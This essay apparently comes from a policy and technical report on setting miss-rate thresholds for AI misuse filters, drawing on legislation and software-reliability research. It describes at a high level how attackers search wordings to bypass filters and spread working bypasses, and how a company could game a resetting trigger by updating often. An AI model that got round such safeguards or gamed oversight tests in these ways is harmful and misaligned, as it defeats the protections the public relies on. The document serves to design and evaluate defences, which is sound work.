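The FRONTIER Act would require safety plans, incident reports and independent reviews, with duties that depend on the developer's size. The nonprofit Fathom (2026), which promotes independent verification of AI, describes the bill's standard as "the adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk". This standard is closer to a component threshold than to a count of deaths, because a verifier has to judge whether the safeguards work. Because "adequate" is not a number, two verifiers could accept different miss rates. The government could revoke the licence of a verifier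 whose work proved unreliable.

Other proposals would go further. According to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), a Senate draft would create a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models. Senator Bernie Sanders and Congressman Greg Casar would ban superintelligent AI permanently. Their bill would also pause work on systems trained with more than 10²⁵ operations until a federal review process was in place (Landes, *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2026). That threshold is based on training compute, so better safeguards would not lift the pause.

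Congress had not passed any of these bills by early December. Democrats will control both chambers from January, but President Trump opposes measures that could slow the industry, according to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). A federal law could also prevent states from adding their own thresholds. Anthropic's draft and the FRONTIER Act as introduced would both override some state rules on audits and incident reports. One of the act's sponsors, Lori Trahan, has since proposed keeping state laws that are more protective.

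### Britain's missing thresholds

Britain has no frontier AI law comparable to the American state laws. Its regulators cannot test a model before release or block it, according to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*. The government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models, but only when companies cooperate.

In November 2026, the House of Commons committee on business and science published *Guardrails for Growth*, which lists ten gaps in British safeguards. The first is that nobody has defined unacceptable harms and risk thresholds. The committee heard that companies use different safety thresholds and judge their own compliance, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*.

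The committee wants ministers to decide which risks society should accept, AISI to supply the technical evidence, and a separate regulator to enforce the resulting requirements. The regulator could pause training, block a release or suspend a service. This division of work could produce failure-rate thresholds, since ministers could set a tolerable level of harm and AISI could estimate how reliable the safeguards must be to keep harm below that level. But the committee does not propose a threshold.

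It also lists the lack of mandatory reports on near misses. A near miss might be a dangerous request that a filter lets through but a human reviewer stops. Such reports would reveal failing safeguards much earlier than reports of deaths or large losses, though they would still omit near misses that nobody noticed.

Prime Minister Andy Burnham has called for international agreement on incident reports and independent checks. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards* reports that AISI will propose international technical standards and that Burnham hopes for an agreement at the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027.

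### Harm thresholds and failing safeguards

Legislators have good reasons to define thresholds by harm. People can debate how many deaths should count as a catastrophe without knowing how a classifier works. The same figure applies to any model, whatever safeguards it has, and stays usable when companies replace their filters. A harm threshold is also hard to game, since a company would struggle to hide 50 deaths but can lower its measured miss rate by choosing easier test requests.

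However, these advantages mostly apply after harm has happened, and even then people may dispute its cause. SB 53 excludes risks from information that was publicly available elsewhere in a similar form, so a developer could argue that an attacker did not need its model. Before any harm, officials have to estimate a risk, and words such as "foreseeable" and "imminent" do not specify how probable the harm must be.

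Waiting for actual harm is a very slow way to detect a failing filter. Suppose a company receives 2,000 dangerous requests a year, and one in 10,000 of those that get through leads to an attack above the harm threshold. At a miss rate of 1 percent, 20 requests get through each year and such an attack happens about once in 500 years. If the miss rate rises to 5 percent, it happens about once in 100 years, so there is a 99 percent chance that the first year after the decline passes without one. A quarterly test of 300 dangerous requests, with a trigger of seven misses, would detect the same decline more than 99 percent of the time.

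The rule that harm must come from a single incident creates another gap. A hundred cyberattacks that each cause $20 million in damage add up to $2 billion, but none of them reaches the threshold, even if the same faulty monitor missed them all.

Fathom supports the FRONTIER Act but wants the government to be able to make companies close known gaps in their safeguards before a catastrophe is imminent. Aviation regulators already work this way. The FAA acts on the rate of single-engine shutdowns, with limits based partly on the risk of losing both engines.

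A regulator could derive a miss-rate limit from a harm threshold in a similar way:

highest acceptable miss rate = tolerable attacks per year / (dangerous requests per year × chance that a missed request leads to an attack)

If the public would tolerate one such attack in 200 years, the limit in the example is 0.005 / (2,000 × 0.0001), or 2.5 percent. The American laws and Anthropic's draft specify how large a catastrophe must be, but not how often one would be tolerable, so the 0.005 does not come from them. The 0.0001, which assumes that one missed request in 10,000 leads to an attack, is mostly guesswork. If it were one in 1,000, the limit would fall to 0.25 percent, and a company would need about 1,200 independent test requests without a miss to show that its filter met it.

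## Whether hardware thresholds fit AI components

The miss-rate limits discussed so far treat a classifier much like a valve or a diesel generator. Some safety engineers consider this a mistake, because valves fail from wear and chance, while a classifier fails because of what it did or did not learn.

### The case against component failure rates

In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) argues that measuring software as if it failed at random is technically infeasible and does not lead engineers to the design flaw behind a failure. Engineers can measure how often a hardware part fails at random because they know what it should do, how long it lasts on average and how long a repair takes. Software failures are systematic, meaning that they result from flaws in the design. Khlaaf's example is two processes wrongly using the same variable at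 the same time.

*Taming Silent Failures* (Yang and Wang, 2025) tests a monitor that checks the pedestrian detector in a simulated self-driving car. The detector failed without warning in 31 of 100 difficult runs, and the monitor caught 29 of these failures. In the other two, the detector had confidently classified a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue, and the monitor had no rule against that. Its miss rate of 6.5 percent therefore depends on how many such runs the test included. With ten instead of two, and the same 29 failures caught, the monitor would have missed 26 percent. One new rule might fix the problem, but no one could tell from the rate alone which rule to add.

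Developers of safety-critical software usually meet higher safety integrity levels by using more rigorous methods, such as formal verification, which proves mathematically that a program meets its specification. Khlaaf explains that many of these methods do not transfer to machine learning, because engineers design how a model learns but not what it learns. A training program without bugs can still produce a filter that fails in one language.

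Khlaaf's own framework ranks risks by severity and likelihood, but she calls estimating the likelihood of AI failures an open problem. She proposes that developers define the conditions in which a system should work and assess each use separately. For a misuse filter, this could mean listing the languages, subjects and kinds of user it covers. A failure-rate threshold also needs such a list, because a miss rate has no clear meaning until someone specifies the requests it applies to.

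*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) addresses who should choose the threshold. It draws on Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of nuclear risk analysis, who held that in a democracy technical experts should estimate risks and society's decision-makers should determine how much risk to accept. Khlaaf and Myers West object that AI companies now do both. They add that a safety case should show that a system meets a limit, not set the limit. In the proposal by Clymer and colleagues, for example, the developer decides how many extra deaths it would accept. This is an argument for public thresholds over ones that companies set for themselves.

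### How low a rate testing can prove

Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues at the train manufacturer Alstom note in *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that AI models typically aim for an accuracy of 80 to 99 percent. The strictest safety level for a railway function allows fewer than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours. They say this gap is why railways do not currently use AI for safety-critical tasks.

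The two figures have different units, so the size of the gap depends on how often a demand arises. Suppose a train meets an obstacle once in 10,000 hours and its detector misses 1 percent of obstacles. The detector then misses one obstacle per million hours, which is within the lowest safety level. To reach the highest level, it would have to miss fewer than one obstacle in 10,000. Testers would need about 30,000 independent trials without a miss to show that.

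Much lower rates are beyond the reach of testing. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculated what a clean test record can prove to someone with no earlier evidence. If a program has run for *t*₀ hours without a failure, the chance that it will run for another *t* hours without one is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

A component that has run without failure in testing has an even chance of running for the same length of time again without failure. An even chance of a billion failure-free hours would therefore require a billion hours of testing without failure, or about 114,000 years.

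Testing more copies of a program in parallel saves time, but not enough to confirm very low failure rates. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, considered a system that should fail on only one in a billion ten-hour missions. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait 114 years on average for the first failure.

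Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also examined whether developers could extrapolate from the improvement after each repair. In one program, five rounds of repairs cut the chance of failure per input from 98 percent to 0.08 percent. On that trend, developers would have to remove about 17 bugs to reach one failure in a billion hours. Finding the last one would take 42 years, even with tests running at 1,000 times normal speed.

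These results rule out claims of one failure in a billion hours, but not a 1 percent limit on misses, which takes 299 trials without a miss to support. Looking back in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini stressed that they had never set a universal numerical limit. What testers can prove depends on the system and the budget. Faster computers have made large simulated tests affordable, so the accuracy of the test matters more. If a filter misses 0.1 percent of harmful requests but 0.5 percent of the requests labelled harmful are harmless, the measured miss rate will be about 0.6 percent, and running more tests will not correct the error.

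### Why a fixed fault has a failure rate

Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, disputes the claim that probabilities suit only random failures. In his view, "systematic" describes how a fault causes a failure, not when failures occur. A program that fails on a particular input will fail on it every time until someone fixes the fault. But nobody knows when that input will next arrive, so the time of the next failure is uncertain.

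A filter might miss every dangerous request in one language. If dangerous requests arrive at random and 1 percent are in that language, each has a 1 percent chance of getting through. The chance of no miss in *n* requests is then 0.99ⁿ, the same as for a component that fails at random on 1 percent of demands. Butler and Finelli use the same formula for software, though they doubt that very low rates can be proven.

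Regulators have also applied failure-rate thresholds to software. Littlewood cites the computer-based primary protection system at Britain's Sizewell B nuclear plant, which was required to fail no more than once per thousand demands. Researchers later evaluated its reliability with extensive statistical tests.

Littlewood and Strigini report that some practitioners they respect still reject probabilities for design faults. These practitioners consider such estimates infeasible and a temptation to self-delusion, and would rather rely on better development practices. But in 2011 the two researchers found little hard evidence of how well those practices work. Engineers did not agree on how reliable software would be if it was built using the methods for a given safety integrity level. Finding out whether a practice works requires counting how often the resulting systems fail.

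This reply justifies measuring a classifier's miss rate, but not copying every remedy from hardware. More frequent proof tests make a valve more reliable because technicians repair the failures they find, but testing a classifier more often doesn't reduce its misses unless someone retrains it. Nor does adding a second copy of the same classifier help in the way a spare valve can when the first wears out, because the second copy will miss the same requests.

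The reply also assumes that the tests resemble real use. Littlewood warns that engineers cannot use a program's measured reliability in one environment to predict its reliability in another. The assumption is less likely to hold for misuse filters because some users try to defeat them.

### Attackers who choose their demands

Software contains many faults that ordinary users almost never encounter. Littlewood cites data from large IBM systems in which about a third of the faults would each appear only once in 5,000 years of operation. If demands arrive at random, such faults hardly affect the failure rate. But an attacker searches for them and can exploit one repeatedly.

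Suppose a filter misses 1 percent of the possible wordings of a dangerous request. An attacker who tries 100 unrelated wordings has about a 63 percent chance of getting at least one through. If the attacker publishes the successful wording and a fifth of all dangerous requests then use it, the filter's miss rate rises from 1 percent to almost 21 percent.

Progress against deliberate attacks has been limited even for image classifiers, which researchers have studied for years. The National Academies report that on one well-established test, the best systems correctly classify little more than 70 percent of images altered to fool them. In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026), Bensalem, Dong and colleagues cite attacks on AI agents that succeed more than 84 percent of the time, and attribute this to gaps in single-layer defences.

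Khlaaf separates safety, which protects the world from a system, from security, which protects the system from attackers. A misuse filter needs both. For careless or unskilled users, the miss rate on typical requests is a reasonable guide. For skilled attackers, the time they need to find a bypass is more informative, so Clymer and colleagues base their risk estimate on testers' effort. A regulator could set a trigger for each group, for example by requiring action if the miss rate on typical requests reaches 5 percent or if a tester finds a reliable bypass in less than 20 hours.

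### Updates that erase the record

Every repair also weakens the evidence from earlier tests. A change that blocks one kind of attack may allow another, and Littlewood points out that there is no upper limit on the harm a bad repair can do. For safety-critical software, he recommends treating the repaired program as new and counting only the failure-free operation since the last change.

AI developers cannot avoid the problem by leaving a filter unchanged. The National Academies note that a system in an open environment keeps encountering things that were not in its training data, so its developers must collect new examples and retrain it.

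A good track record offers only modest reassurance about a component's next version. According to Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper, if a development method has succeeded *n* times out of *n* and there is no other evidence, the expected chance that it will succeed next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). If a method has produced ten versions of a filter and all ten met their limit, the expected chance that the eleventh will also meet it is 11/12, or about 92 percent.

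Retesting after an update is easier for a filter than for reactor software, because a company can send a filter thousands of test requests in an hour. A filter that changes every two weeks would need 26 sets of 299 trials without a failure each year, or 7,774 trials, to support a 1 percent limit for each version. Each set would need new requests, and writing and labelling them would cost more than running them.

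### Filters that miss the same requests

Companies often use several classifiers in the hope that one will catch what another misses. If two filters each miss 5 percent of dangerous requests independently, both miss only 0.25 percent. But some requests are difficult for any filter. Suppose each filter misses 41 percent of the hardest tenth of requests and 1 percent of the rest. Each still misses 5 percent overall, but together they miss

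0.1 × 0.41² + 0.9 × 0.01² = 0.0169

or about 1.7 percent, nearly seven times the first estimate. This assumes that the filters fail independently within each group, so the true figure could be higher still, up to 5 percent if both always miss the same requests.

Littlewood and Strigini describe the same effect in programs that separate teams write from one specification. If one program fails on an input, that suggests the input is difficult, so the other is more likely to fail on it too. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini still find clear evidence in *Modelling software design diversity* that using several programs brings some improvement over a single version.

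Butler and Finelli show how much a system's estimated failure rate can depend on the assumption that its programs fail independently. They consider three programs that run once a second, each with a one-in-a-million chance of failure per run. The system fails if at least two fail together. If the programs fail independently, the chance of a system failure within an hour is about one in 100 million. Without that assumption, it could be as high as one in 100.

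Independence matters much less when each layer checks for a different problem and all of them have to work. Bensalem and colleagues propose three such layers for AI agents. The first checks a plan against the user's intentions and rules, the second checks whether the surroundings are suitable, and the third controls the agent's movements. If each layer works 99 percent of the time, all three work 97.03 percent of the time when their failures are independent, and at least 97 percent of the time however their failures are related.

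For filters that look for the same kind of request, the safest approach is to send each test request through the whole stack and count how many get past every filter. This doesn't assume that the filters fail independently. It would be impractical for a limit of one failure in a billion, but a limit of 1 percent requires relatively few tests.

### A worked trigger for a classifier

Suppose a company regularly sends labelled harmful requests, called probes, through its live filter. It chooses them at random from a large pool that reflects real attacks. A miss rate of 1 percent is acceptable and 5 percent is not. The company uses the same resetting test as the diesel researchers, with a false-alarm parameter of 0.05 and a missed-detection parameter of 0.10. After *n* probes, the limits on the total number of misses, with rounded coefficients, are

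- action: 1.75 + 0.025*n*
- reset: −1.36 + 0.025*n*

After 100 probes, the action line is at 4.25 misses, so the company must act if there have been five. The count resets after 55 probes with no misses, or after 95 with one.

| Probes since the last reset | Misses that oblige action |
|---|---|
| 2 to 10 | 2 |
| 11 to 50 | 3 |
| 51 to 90 | 4 |
| 91 to 130 | 5 |

The named party, the response and the deadlines could be the same as in the weapons-filter example at the start. The company would also need a limit on false alarms, measured with harmless probes.

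As with the diesels, the two parameters are not the rule's actual error rates. Following every possible sequence of misses gives its real performance:

| True miss rate | Average number of probes before action | Chance of action within 100 probes |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 2,800 | 3% |
| 2.5% | about 290 | 26% |
| 5% | about 79 | 73% |

Under the resetting rule, with 300 probes a quarter, the company would detect a 5 percent miss rate in less than a month on average. The earlier fixed rule, seven misses in 300, gives a result only at the end of the quarter. But the resetting rule produces more false alarms. At a true miss rate of 1 percent, it would require action in about 10 percent of quarters, compared with about 3 percent for the fixed rule.

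Each update should also restart the count, but a company could exploit this by updating often. If it updated a filter that misses 5 percent of probes after every 50 probes, 47 percent of versions would trigger action. If it updated after every ten, only 9 percent would. The rule should therefore require a minimum number of probes for each version, preferably before release.

### When the probes do not resemble real attacks

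The calculation assumes that a probe is as likely to get through as a real dangerous request. Suppose the filter misses 1 percent of the requests in the company's pool, but a tenth of real attackers now use a method that isn't in the pool. If the filter misses that method 60 percent of the time, the real miss rate is 6.9 percent, well above the unacceptable level. The filter still misses only 1 percent of the probes, so the rule would require action about once in 2,800 probes, and only by chance.

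It also assumes that the probes are independent. If the company sends each request in five similar wordings, one after another, and the filter catches or misses all five together, a single missed request is enough to trigger action. At a true miss rate of 1 percent, action would be triggered about once in 500 probes instead of once in 2,800. Choosing one wording at random from each group would avoid this problem.

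Wrong labels cause false alarms too. If 3 percent of the probes labeled harmful are actually harmless, a filter that correctly lets them through and has a true miss rate of 1 percent will appear to miss about 4 percent.

Finally, the rule assumes that the miss rate stays constant between resets, apart from the deterioration it is meant to detect. A published bypass can change the rate within hours, and drift can change it more slowly. The company can add new attacks to the pool as testers, users and investigators find them, but it has to guess how common each one is, because it sees only the attacks somebody noticed. It should also have to act on any confirmed bypass that works repeatedly, even if the count is below the action line.
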